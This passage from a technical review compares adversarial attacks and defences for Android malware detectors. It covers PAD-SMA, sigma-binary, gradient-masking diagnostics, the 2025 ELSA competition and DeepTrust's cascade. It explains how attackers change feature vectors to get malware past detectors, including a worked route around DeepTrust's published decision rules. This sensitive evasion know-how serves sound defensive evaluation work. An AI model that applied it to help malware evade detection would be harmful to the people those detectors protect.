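| Mixture-trained | 9.61 | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |
| KDE | 5.53 | 93.07 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| DLA | 4.28 | 91.20 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| DNN+ | 6.22 | 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
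| ICNN | 10.63 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |

The best defence depends on the budget. At 10 changes, the mixture-trained network is the hardest to evade, 13 points ahead of PAD-SMA. At 50 changes, its lead grows to almost 25 points. With no limit, PAD-SMA leads by two points. Beyond 50 changes, sigma-binary gains another 31 points against the mixture-trained network but fewer than 5 against PAD-SMA. This may be because PAD-SMA's adversary detector was trained on vectors with thousands of extra features, so heavy padding helps an attacker little.

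Jafari and Shameli-Sendi conclude that mixture training suits settings where small changes are likely and that PAD-SMA suits those where attackers change a lot. The advice about small changes is well supported. Against an attacker with no limit on changes, however, PAD-SMA catches 169 of the 3,104 apps and the mixture-trained network 105, so neither is much use. The paper gives only one result per defence, with no spread over repeated training runs. Grosse and colleagues found that small changes in training could shift an undefended network's evasion rate by more than 20 points, so retraining both defences could easily reverse the two-point difference between them.

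Adversarial training still made a large difference at small budgets. A typical successful attack needed 4 changes against the undefended network and 30 against the mixture-trained one. A higher false-alarm rate can't explain all of this gain. ICNN flags slightly more benign apps than PAD-SMA, but at 10 changes sigma-binary evades ICNN with 94.75% of the malware and PAD-SMA with 36.34%. The two defences have the same structure and differ mainly in PAD-SMA's training on attacked malware.

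Without adversarial training, a second detector hardly helped. KDE and DLA lowered the success rate at 10 changes by less than four points compared with no defence. ICNN matched the undefended network exactly, and DNN+ was slightly easier to evade.

The second detectors do better when the attacker ignores them. Against such an attacker, DNN+ let through 61.37% of the malware and PAD-SMA only 3.32%. Two other figures for PAD-SMA in this test would mislead a reader. One row of the paper's table excludes apps with a "not sure" verdict and shows the same attack succeeding on 100% of the rest, because the only apps left are the 3.32% that evaded. PAD-SMA also has the lowest median number of changes of all the defences, 2, because the median covers only the 103 apps on which the attack worked.

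### How much of the gain belongs to the new attack

The abstract of the 2025 paper compares sigma-binary's 94.56% success rate on PAD-SMA with a rate below 16.55% for earlier gradient attacks. The 16.55% is 100% minus the 83.45% accuracy from 2023. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's own runs of older attacks give a different baseline. The table shows how often each attack evaded each detector, in percent, with no limit on the attack budget.

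| Attack | PAD-SMA | Mixture-trained | rFGSM-trained | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 36.82 | 65.37 | 68.36 | 100 |
| Mimicry | 67.20 | 83.09 | 83.92 | 99.81 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 69.14 | 32.76 | 79.96 | 100 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 75.52 | 84.09 | 85.47 | 100 |
| Sigma-zero | 79.64 | 92.56 | 85.95 | 100 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 79.90 | 91.75 | 89.21 | 100 |
| Sigma-binary | 94.56 | 96.62 | 99.45 | 100 |

PGD-ℓ2, an attack that Li and colleagues had also used, evaded PAD-SMA on 79.90% of the malware. About 63 of the 78 points between 16.55% and 94.56% therefore appeared with PGD-ℓ2, and sigma-binary added about 15. Those 15 points matter because they cut the share of malware that PAD-SMA detects from 20.1% to 5.4%. On the rFGSM-trained network, sigma-binary cut the detected share from 10.8% to 0.6%.

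Sigma-binary did 14 points better than sigma-zero on the rFGSM-trained network and 15 points better on PAD-SMA, even though sigma-zero also approximates the number of changes and was given prioritised rounding at the end of its run. The remaining differences, which may explain the gain, are mainly sigma-binary's adjustable margin and its rounding inside the loop. No experiment removes only one of these, so their separate contributions are unknown.

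Long runs alone don't make an attack strong. PGD-ℓ1 evaded the mixture-trained network on 32.76% of the malware, while sigma-binary evaded it on 65.17% with at most 50 changes. PGD-ℓ1 moves one feature at a time and had 10,000 iterations, so a shortage of steps can't explain why it missed vectors 50 changes away. Relying on PGD-ℓ1 would also have put the mixture-trained network well ahead of PAD-SMA at an unlimited budget, although PAD-SMA is ahead under every other attack in the table.

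The seven attacks together might evade more often than sigma-binary alone, but the paper doesn't give the combined rate.

### The same attacks, two years apart

Four attacks on PAD-SMA appear in both the 2023 and 2025 papers, with the same dataset and an attacker who knows both detectors. The figures are the percentage of malware that evaded detection.

| Attack | 2023 | 2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
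| PGD-ℓ1 | 15.13 | 69.14 | 54 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 4.10 | 79.90 | 76 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.55 | 75.52 | 75 |
| Mimicry (30 benign apps in 2023) | 46.32 | 67.20 | 21 |

The decision rules can't explain much of this, because both groups set the adversary detector's threshold to reject 5% of the unmodified apps in the validation set and counted "not sure" as a detection.

The change in rounding probably explains part of the roughly 75-point rises for PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞. In 2023, both attacks rounded every feature to the nearest whole value at the end. PGD-ℓ∞ tends to end with thousands of additions, which PAD-SMA's adversary detector learned to recognise. Prioritised rounding tests the sparser vectors on the way to that end point and stops at the first that passes both detectors. Rounding can't explain the 54-point rise for PGD-ℓ1, because that attack switches whole features on or off and the 2025 results table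 doesn't mark it as rounded.

More iterations are another likely cause. PGD-ℓ1 went from 500 iterations in 2023 to 10,000 in 2025, and PGD-ℓ2 went from 200 to 10,000. At the step length listed in 2023, PGD-ℓ2 could move a total distance of only 0.4 in 200 steps, but could move 20 in 10,000. Switching on n features completely takes a distance of √n, so 20 is enough for 400 features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tuned the step sizes to each defence, whereas the 2023 attacks searched over the penalty λ for each app but used fixed step sizes. The 2025 results don't separate the effect of tuning from that of longer runs.

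Mimicry uses no gradients, fractional values or step sizes, so none of these changes could have made it stronger. Its success may depend on how many benign apps guide it, and the 2025 paper doesn't give that number. In 2023, mimicry evaded PAD-SMA on 16% of the malware with one benign app, 40% with ten and 46% with thirty. If each further tripling added another six points, reaching 67% would take more than a thousand benign apps. The 2025 version may have used that many, or it may have searched differently, since Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe it as repeatedly querying the detector and adjusting the changes. If it did neither, the copy of PAD-SMA was easier to evade than the original.

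The hardest explanation to rule out is that the retrained copy was less robust than the original. The two performed similarly on unmodified apps, where the original flagged 99.65% of the malware and the copy 99.19%. The undefended networks in the two studies were also similar, at 97.70% and 97.38% accuracy. The copy resisted attacks that ignored the adversary detector, with sigma-binary getting 3.32% of the malware past it. The stepwise mixture got the same percentage past the original, presumably by chance. So the copy wasn't obviously broken, but similar accuracy on unmodified apps doesn't guarantee similar robustness.

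The 2025 attack may also have been less restricted. Li and colleagues built a graph of side-effect features, which change together in a real app. Their attack adds up the gradients of linked features to decide whether to change them together. The printed 2025 algorithms have no such step, so some of the vectors that evaded the copy may not correspond to any working app. Li and colleagues left this restriction out of adversarial training, arguing that a detector that resists the best unrestricted attack also resists the best restricted one. By that standard, unrestricted changes are a fair test of PAD-SMA in feature space.

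The evidence suggests that the 2023 gradient attacks were too weak, though the difference between the two models may have contributed to a lesser extent. Running the 2025 attacks on the original detector, or the 2023 attacks with their old settings on the copy, would test this. If the old settings also gave about 4% for PGD-ℓ2 on the copy, the change in settings would account for nearly all of the rise.

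### Additions and removals

The attack behind these success rates can remove features from the malware as well as add them, because its rounding algorithm sets a feature to 1 if the attack raised it above its original value and to 0 otherwise. The bounds in the clipping step determine which features it may remove, and the results don't separate additions from removals. The PGD attacks of 2023 could also remove some features, so this ability alone doesn't explain the gap between the two years, though the exact bounds may have differed.

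They do affect comparisons with the 2018 results for rFGSM training, where the attacker could only add Windows functions. In Li and Li's tests on Drebin, allowing removals lowered the rFGSM-trained network's robust accuracy by 19 points and the mixture-trained network's by only two. If the same holds on Malscan, an addition-only attacker making 10 changes would succeed less often than the re-test's 51.35% against the rFGSM-trained network, but about as often as its 23.32% against the mixture-trained network. The gap between these two defences at small budgets may therefore be narrower under the addition-only rule than the 28 points in the re-test.

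## Signs of gradient masking in the published tables

The gradient attacks that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran on PAD-SMA in 2025 found evasive vectors that attacks of the same names had missed in 2023. A gradient attack can miss such vectors because of poor settings, such as too few steps or careless rounding, or because the model's gradients steer the search away from them, which researchers call gradient masking. An attacker who searches in another way can still find these vectors, so an evaluator has to ask whether masking produced a high robustness figure.

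### What gradient masking means

Papernot and colleagues gave "gradient masking" its usual meaning in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), applying it to defences whose models have no useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. Its output jumps from one label to another, so an attack has no gradient to follow. But an attacker can build a smooth imitation of the classifier, attack that, and use the resulting inputs against the original.

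In one test, an image classifier was trained on one-step gradient attacks that changed each pixel by 0.15, then attacked with changes of 0.3. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10.1% of the time. Attacks that used the gradients of a substitute network, trained to copy the classifier's answers, succeeded 38.5% of the time, although the attacker knew less. When the training changes were also 0.3, both kinds of attack succeeded less than 2% of the time.

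*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven contained a step with no derivative, some used randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. Training can also produce a model whose gradients mislead attacks, even if its design has none of these features. This kind of masking is the most relevant to malware detectors, because most of the defences in the earlier sections are ordinary networks with adversarial training.

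Numerical limits can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballot images, describes models so confident that they output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. Their computed gradients were therefore zero, and the study fixed this by changing the attack's loss. Sigma-binary avoids much of this problem because it uses the difference between the network's raw outputs, which keeps changing after the probability reaches 1.

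### The warning signs

A robust model and a masked one both resist a gradient attack, so evaluators look for results that a working attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it.
- **An attack without gradients beats a gradient attack that has full knowledge of the model.** Extra knowledge should not make an attacker worse.
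- **Random sampling finds evasive inputs that the gradient attack missed.**
- **Success does not rise with the budget.**
- **An attack with no budget fails on some inputs.**

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes the same budget checks, as well as a test that doubles the iterations. Athalye and colleagues caution that their signs of masking may not fit every case.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, 2021) used a list of this kind to check classifiers of handwritten digits for gradient masking. The training method added noise to protect the privacy of the training data, and earlier researchers had found that some noise settings seemed to make the classifiers more robust. With the two highest noise levels and a loose cap on gradient size, the success rate of an iterative gradient attack levelled off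 after about ten steps and never reached 100%. A second network design with the same settings did not show this plateau. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that some settings had masked the gradients.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treats masking as a matter of degree and adds another sign, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under stronger attacks. One image classifier in that study, trained on one-step attacks, kept 88.5% accuracy against the one-step attack and none against an iterative attack of the same size. A classifier trained on iterative attacks kept 27% against the one-step attack and 23% against the iterative one. Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. For the masked networks, it rose steeply near the original image and then fell, so a large step overshot the region where the classifier was wrong.

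### Why binary features complicate the diagnosis

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an attacker on a binary vector can only make full ones. Consider an invented detector with two absent features, a and b, and the score

1 + 0.1a + 0.1b − 3 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A positive score means malware.

| a | b | Score | Verdict |
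|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Malware |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | Malware |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | Malware |
| 1 | 1 | −1.8 | Benign |

At the original vector, the derivative of the score is +0.1 for each feature, so adding either one appears to make the program more suspicious to the detector. The 2016 attack stops immediately because neither derivative is negative. dFGSM pushes both features downwards, but they are already at 0, so it returns the original malware. An evaluation using either attack would count the sample as robust at k = 2, although an attacker who tried all three possible changes would evade the detector. Running either attack for more iterations would not change the result.

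These gradients are correct, and no design trick has hidden anything. The slope becomes useful only where a + b exceeds 1, where each derivative changes to −2.9. A fractional attack that started at a = b = 0.6 would follow this slope to (1, 1). A random starting point would fall in this region half the time; otherwise the attack would slide back to (0, 0).

Attacks that test whole flips can also succeed. GRAMS begins by flipping eight features and checking the result, so here it would flip both features and keep the changes. In a real detector with 10,000 features, it would find the pair only if both ranked high enough by gradient. A mimicry attack would succeed if one of its benign apps contained both features.

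A fractional attack can also succeed against a detector that no binary vector evades. Suppose the detector has a single feature a, which is initially absent, and the score is 1 − 4a + 8 · ReLU(a − 0.5). The score is 1 at both a = 0 and a = 1, so the detector is robust, but it falls to −1 at a = 0.5, so a fractional attack would evade the detector and then fail after rounding. An evaluator who blamed the rounding or suspected masking would be looking for a binary vector that doesn't exist.

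When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the reason may be a larger budget rather than gradient masking. A one-step attack with a step of 1 can add thousands of features at once, while an attack that adds one feature per iteration can add at most 50 in 50 iterations. The comparison is fair only when both attacks are allowed to change the same number of features.

Random sampling is also a weak check for gradient masking on binary vectors. An app with 50 of 10,000 features can add two more in about 49.5 million ways. If only one of those pairs evades detection, 100,000 random pairs have a 0.2% chance of including it. Failing to find an evasion this way is therefore weak evidence against masking, though finding one still proves that the gradient attack missed something.

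An unlimited attack with a success rate below 100% is the sign that needs the most careful interpretation. Athalye and colleagues take it as proof that the attack needs improving. That is correct if the attacker can add and remove every feature, because the attack could then copy the feature vector of any benign app that the detector accepts. Under the addition-only rule, some samples may have no evasive version, as the first section explained, so a success rate below 100% does not necessarily mean masking.

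### The rFGSM-trained detector on Malscan

Li and colleagues attacked the rFGSM-trained and mixture-trained networks alongside PAD-SMA in 2023. Neither network has a second detector, so an attack only has to fool one model. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on the 3,100 malicious Malscan apps in the test set.

| Attack | Undefended | rFGSM-trained | Mixture-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.13 | 99.16 | 99.61 |
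| rFGSM | 0.00 | 99.16 | 99.55 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.00 | 99.16 | 99.52 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 34.13 | 63.94 | 81.55 |
| BGA | 0.00 | 10.97 | 95.68 |
| 2016 attack | 0.00 | 9.13 | 77.26 |
| BCA | 0.00 | 8.97 | 77.03 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 71.68 |
| Mimicry×30 | 7.00 | 39.94 | 52.48 |
| "Max" mixture | 0.00 | 5.74 | 61.77 |
| Iterated "max" mixture | 0.00 | 1.65 | 47.07 |

The rFGSM-trained network catches 99.16% of the malware with or without an rFGSM attack, but BCA lowers its robust accuracy to 8.97% and the iterated mixture lowers it to 1.65%. The rFGSM result alone would make the network look almost perfect.

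The gap doesn't look like masking, because the attacks that broke the network also use gradients. BCA, which follows the gradient one feature at a time, got 91% of the malware past the network within its limit of 100 additions. Mimicry, which uses no gradients, did worse than BCA, as expected on an unmasked model. An unlimited attack that fails is another sign of masking, but the iterated mixture, which had no cap, evaded detection on more than 98% of the apps.

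The network's training offers a better explanation. Although the network is named after rFGSM, Li and colleagues trained it with PGD-ℓ∞, using 50 iterations with a step size of 0.02, which is enough to add thousands of features. The rFGSM test nearly repeats the training attack, since it uses the same step size for 100 iterations and also changes many features at once. BCA instead tests whether the network recognises malware with a few well-chosen additions.

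The results for KDE, another detector in the same test, support this reading. KDE adds a second model to the undefended network. rFGSM got every malicious app past the undefended network, but adding KDE raised detection to 98.13%. Under BCA, detection with KDE was 1.19%. KDE doesn't retrain the malware network, so it can't have changed that network's gradients, although KDE's own gradients do enter the attack's objective. The simplest explanation is that KDE flags heavily altered vectors and misses lightly altered ones.

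BGA doesn't fully fit this explanation. It can also flip many features per iteration, yet it lowered the rFGSM-trained network to 10.97% on Malscan. On Drebin, BGA left the network at 95.55%, while BCA left it at 47.73%. BGA flips only the features with larger-than-typical derivatives, so it may have changed far fewer features on Malscan, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues don't report the number of changes.

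This network would count as masked by the sign Gomes proposes, because its accuracy collapses under a stronger attack. An image classifier trained on one-step attacks showed much the same pattern, and iterative gradient attacks also broke it completely. Gomes is openly unsure about the argument for this sign, which stretches the term "masking" to cover any model fitted to one attack. On the Malscan network, the largest gradient entries were useful, and rFGSM failed only because it followed all the entries at once. Whether or not this counts as masking, the 99.16% reflects the weakness of rFGSM rather than the robustness of the detector. The same is probably true of the 2018 network's result against dFGSM, which evaded it 6.4% of the time, while the 2016 attack evaded it 99.2% of the time.

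An attack that makes many changes can also appear to get worse as it runs longer. In the tests where the attacker ignored the second detector, Li and colleagues found that accuracy under rFGSM fell and then recovered for KDE, DLA and ICNN as iterations increased. They attribute the fall to random rounding, which switches on only a few features in the early iterations. The recovery suggests that the attack reported its latest vector even if an earlier one had evaded detection. An evaluator could mistake the recovery for gradient masking, but saving every evasive vector would prevent it.

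### The mixture-trained detector

The mixture-trained network saw malware with only a few additions during training, because its attacks included PGD-ℓ1 as well as ones that make many changes. Its robust accuracy under BCA is therefore 77.03% instead of 8.97%. rFGSM is still uninformative, since under it the network misses only two more of the 3,100 apps than it does without an attack.

Mimicry×30 leaves 52.48%, less than any single gradient attack and less than the "max" mixture, which leaves 61.77%. Only the iterated mixture leaves less, at 47.07%. The same order holds on Drebin, where mimicry leaves 70.64%, the "max" mixture 80.64% and the iterated mixture 69.64%. Mimicry uses no gradients, so the fact that it beat every single attack that does is a warning sign of gradient masking.

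The iterated mixture gains 15 points over one round, which shows that gradients were still somewhat useful and that the single attacks were stopping too early. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later confirmed this on their copy of the network, where sigma-binary evaded detection for 96.62% of the malware and mimicry for 83.09%.

PGD-ℓ1 is the exception. In 2023 it evaded the network on 28% of the malware with 500 iterations, and in 2025 it evaded the copy on 33% with 10,000. The networks are not identical, but a gain of about five percentage points from twenty times as many steps suggests that the search was stuck. A trap like the one in the two-feature detector could cause this. Adversarial training on small sets of additions might teach a network to raise its score for each addition that used to help the attacker, while some combinations of additions still evade it.

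The attack itself could also be at fault. As printed, PGD-ℓ1 puts its whole step on the feature with the largest derivative, even if that feature has already reached its limit. It may then waste its remaining steps on the same feature, as the BCA formula printed in 2018 could. The released code may skip such features. Checking the vectors on which PGD-ℓ1 stops can show whether the attack is wasting steps while other absent features still have helpful derivatives, or whether the network's gradients leave it no useful step.

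### Mimicry against PAD-SMA

In Li and colleagues' 2023 tests, PAD-SMA showed the strongest sign of masking. Mimicry×30 evaded it on 46.32% of Malscan malware, while the best gradient attack, which had full access to both detectors, evaded it on 16.55%. Even mimicry with a single benign app, which involves almost no search, evaded it on 16.32%.

A poor objective can produce the same warning signs as masking, because in both cases an attack without gradients finds what the gradient attack missed. A gradient attack can find the highest value of its objective and still miss an evasive vector, as in the example with vectors A and B in the 2023 section. A better objective, such as sigma-binary's, fixes this problem.

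By 2025 this sign of gradient masking had mostly disappeared. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, mimicry evaded the copy of PAD-SMA on 67.20% of the malware. Sigma-zero, sigma-binary and three PGD attacks all did better, with sigma-binary reaching 94.56%, and only CW did worse. Gradients lead to evasive vectors for almost every app on this copy, so the 2023 gap came mainly from weak gradient attacks or a poor objective.

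PGD-ℓ1 beat mimicry by only two points, so mimicry guided by more benign apps could outperform it. The tuned attacks also ran only on a copy of PAD-SMA, and the original may have masked its gradients more.

### A direct test for masking in 2025

In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) tested a malware detector directly for gradient masking. Their detector reads 2,381 features of Windows programs, many of them numbers such as file size, so its results don't carry over to binary vectors. It estimates its uncertainty about each program and, when that is high, stores the features with less precision and gives more weight to a second classifier that works on raw properties of the file.

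Reducing precision is a form of rounding, which has no useful derivative. To get around this, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used two techniques from Athalye and colleagues. One computes the detector's output normally but ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient. The other averages the gradient over the detector's random choices. They also ran two attacks that don't use gradients.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Query cap |
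|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient attacks | 31.2% to 37.2% | not given | not given |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 24.3% | 2,847 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump (no gradients) | 18.7% | 1,923 | 3,000 |
| Gradient attack adapted to the defence | 31.5% | 38 | 50 |

The paper concludes that the robustness is genuine because the attacks without gradients did no better than the gradient attacks. As expected without gradient masking, the one-step attack also succeeded less often with changes of 0.3 than an iterative attack did with changes of 0.1.

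The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi don't report how the gradient-free attacks perform on an undefended detector, so their low success rate may reflect the cap of 3,000 queries, which allows little more than one query per feature. The adapted attack uses more information about the detector and should be the strongest, but it evaded detection less often than the CW attack, which reached 37.2%. The adapted attack's limit of 50 queries was probably too low. The paper also gives no success rate for an unlimited attack.

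Chaudhary and Doppalpudi attribute the detector's results against CW to "gradient disruption" from the reduced precision. Their explanation comes close to describing gradient masking, so a longer adapted attack is the most important test to run.

### Separating the causes

These cases suggest a procedure for evaluators, to run at a fixed budget and with a fixed set of allowed changes:

1. **Attack an undefended network with the same settings.** In 2023, PGD-ℓ2 left 34.13% of the malware detected on the undefended Malscan network, so its results on the defended ones say little. CW with ordinary rounding evaded an undefended network only 49.45% of the time, against 100% with prioritised rounding. An attack that fails here has a fault of its own.
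2. **Tune the attack to the defended model.** Save every evasive vector it passes through, double the iterations until success stops rising, vary the step size, and start from several random points. If success rises sharply, the earlier settings were too weak.
3. **Change the objective.** If the defence has a second detector, check whether the attack is returning vectors that fool one detector and fail the other by a wide margin.
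4. **Run attacks that use no gradients.** Mimicry with a growing number of benign apps, searches that test whole flips, and vectors made against another network all qualify. Any evasive vector they find counts against the detector, whatever the cause.
5. **Examine the vectors that only those attacks found.** Add their features to the original malware one at a time and compare the change in score with the change that the gradient predicts. If the gradient points away from additions that work together, as in the two-feature detector, the model has masked them. If it points towards them, the gradient attack should have found them and its settings still need work.

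A detector that passes every step may still have evasive vectors that no search found. Sigma-binary failed on 169 of the 3,104 apps it tried against the copy of PAD-SMA, and neither the 2025 success rates nor these five steps can show how many of those apps have no evasive vector at all. To find out, an evaluator has to check every allowed change or prove that none of them works.

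## 2025 to 2026: Competition budgets and the number of features real changes touch

The earlier studies each chose their own budget, attack and false-alarm rate, so their figures are hard to compare. In April 2025 a competition tested every entrant with the same attack, budgets and limit on false alarms. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues ran it at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, as part of ELSA, a European research project. Two of the organisers, Ambra Demontis and Battista Biggio, had worked on Sec-SVM, the 2017 linear detector with capped weights. One track tested detectors on altered feature vectors, another on altered app files, and a third on newer, unaltered apps.

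### The rules

In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the competition's rules and their own winning entry. The feature-vector track used the Drebin scheme, which yielded 1,461,078 features on the 75,000 training apps from 2017 to 2019. Entrants could use all of the features or a subset. The test set contained 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

An entry qualified only if it flagged at most 1% (50) of the benign apps. The organisers' attack could then change up to 25, 50 or 100 features in each malicious app. The winner was the entry that still detected the largest share of malware at 100 changes, and the results at 50, 25 and 0 changes broke ties.

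Neither the competition page nor the winners' paper gives a reason for the budgets of 25, 50 and 100 changes. The paper does justify the 1% ceiling on false positives, on the grounds that false alarms annoy users and block legitimate apps. A hundred changes are very few compared with the 1.46 million features on the list, but a lot for one app. The average malicious app in the original Drebin collection had 62 features, so 100 additions would bring it to 162, though newer apps may start with more.

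### What the official attack does

The attack is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. Draw up many candidate lists of changes, using features found in benign apps.
2. Apply each list to the malware vector and record the malware score that the detector returns.
3. Favour the lists with the lowest scores, exchange changes between pairs of lists, and replace some changes at random.
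4. Repeat until a vector evades or the iterations run out.

The search needs no gradients, so it works on any model that returns a score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also ran it on XGBoost, a detector built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Detection fell from 73.4% to 0.2% at 25 changes and to zero at 50, so the search is at least strong enough to break an undefended model.

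The attack can add features and can remove all but certain types, which its code marks as addition-only. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with those of the 2018 addition-only tests on Windows programs.

The attack uses each entry's own score to guide a new search against every detector. It does not change its method or objective to suit a detector's design, and it has no access to the model's internal parameters. An attacker who has the model is stronger, although the winners' paper calls the score-based attack a worst-case scenario.

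Entrants also had access to the attack while they built their detectors. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, told them in its announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, to run the evaluation code themselves and submit the results. The winning team used the attack during development, choosing its adversarial-training settings by the geometric mean of detection rates at 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes on part of its validation data. In the earlier contest that GRAMS won, teams prepared their detectors without seeing their opponents' attacks.

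### DeepTrust and its rivals

The table gives the percentage of the 1,250 malicious apps that each detector caught at each budget. The false-alarm column gives the number of the 5,000 benign apps that each detector flagged.

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |
| Sec-SVM (organisers' baseline) | 22 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
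| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Drebin (organisers' baseline) | 18 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SAdvNet alone (not entered) | 85 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| wAdvNet alone (not entered) | 22 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |

SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new apps while keeping the correct verdicts of its earlier version. SAdvNet and wAdvNet are the two networks inside DeepTrust.

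DeepTrust won clearly, catching 249 malicious apps at 100 changes to Sec-SVM's 68, a lead the paper's abstract expresses as 266%. But four in five malicious apps evaded it at that budget, and more than half did at 25 changes. The lower places also depended on which budget decided the ranking, since C-PCT was slightly ahead of SVM-CB at 25 changes and behind it at 100.

Some of DeepTrust's lead may come from its higher false-alarm rate. It flagged 49 benign apps, one short of the limit, while Sec-SVM flagged 22. Lowering Sec-SVM's threshold until it also flagged 49 would have raised its detection rate at every budget, though nobody has reported by how much. The limit only caps false alarms, so detectors can be compared at different false-alarm rates. Demontis and colleagues drew their 2017 curves at a fixed rate, which puts detectors on an equal footing.

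### An attack designed for the cascade

DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of checks. SAdvNet, which was trained on malware with up to 100 changed features, gives a malware score f₁. wAdvNet, which had weaker training and raises fewer false alarms, gives a malware score f₂. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

1. If f₁ is at least 0.78, output f₁, so the verdict is malicious.
2. Otherwise, if f₂ is at least 0.5, output f₂, so the verdict is again malicious.
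3. Otherwise, run an anomaly detector on wAdvNet's internal representation of the app. If its output a is at least 0.5, output f₂, which is now below 0.5, so the verdict is benign.
4. Otherwise, output f₁. The verdict is malicious if f₁ is at least 0.5.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which network produced the score and must adapt to each network in turn, including a third time when SAdvNet returns in the last step. That argument depends on the attacker's ignorance, and the team has published its code. Written out, the rules give a benign verdict exactly when

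f₂ < 0.5 and ( f₁ < 0.5 or ( f₁ < 0.78 and a ≥ 0.5 ) )

The last step therefore adds no obstacle, because SAdvNet gives the same vector the same score both times. An attacker with the code can look for a vector on which the larger of f₁ and f₂ is below 0.5. Both are ordinary neural networks with gradients, so the attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi aimed at PAD-SMA's two detectors would need little change.

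The official attack sees only the final score, and that score can steer it the wrong way. The following values are invented:

| Vector | f₁ | f₂ | Score the attack sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Malicious |
| Version A | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | Malicious |
| Version B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Malicious |
| Version C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 or 0.45 | Benign |

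Version B is closer to evasion than A on both networks, but its visible score is higher because f₁ has dropped below 0.78 and the cascade now reports f₂. The attack therefore ranks A as the better candidate and tends to search around it. It can still reach C, since genetic algorithms keep some poorer candidates, but the score makes this less likely. The problem resembles gradient masking, with a misleading score instead of a misleading gradient.

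The cascade could also be truly harder to evade, because a vector has to satisfy conditions on two networks at once. At 100 changes it caught 19.9% of the malware, against 12.4% for SAdvNet alone and 4.3% for wAdvNet alone. Those figures can't show whether the extra detections come from malware with no evasive vector or from a search that failed to find one. At 25 changes the cascade did worse than SAdvNet alone, which is consistent with its rules, since they let through some apps that SAdvNet scores between 0.5 and 0.78.

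The team's experiments with simpler cascades give limited support to the design. In the best case at 25 changes, putting an undefended network behind an adversarially trained one raised detection from 31.4% to 40.1%. At 100 changes, detection rose from 10.0% to 10.6%, or seven apps, while false alarms rose from 53 to 83. Another cascade detected 82.2% of unmodified malware, though its first network alone detected 84.2%. The published rule for these cascades flags every app that either network scores at 0.5 or more, so if the first network alone uses the same threshold, either the table or the description of the rule must be wrong.

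DeepTrust was not an official entrant in the test on altered app files, but its detection rate there fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, while the same attack cut Drebin's from 77.3% to 3.8%. The changes this attack can make to real apps may have little effect on DeepTrust's networks, or the misleading score may have stopped the search early. Rerunning the attack with the larger of f₁ and f₂ as its score would distinguish between these explanations. No such retest appears to have been published, so DeepTrust's 19.9% is an upper bound from a single search that didn't use the model's structure.

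### From planned changes to side-effect features

The competition's budget limits changes to the feature vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* explains why a change to a real program is usually larger than planned. If x is the original vector and δ the change the attacker wants, the altered program has the vector

x + δ + η

where η holds the side-effect features. To add a function call, for example, an attacker may also have to add the values that the call needs and the code it depends on, and these can switch on other features. Side-effect features don't follow the gradient, so they may help or harm the evasion.

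Pierazzi and colleagues tested this with an attack that inserts pieces of benign apps into malicious ones. It evaded both Drebin's linear detector and Sec-SVM on every app that their tools could modify without an error. They set no cap on the total number of features. Because early versions of the attack added too many permissions, they let each inserted piece add at most one, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They did not limit other statistics of the altered apps, which stayed reasonably close to those of benign apps.

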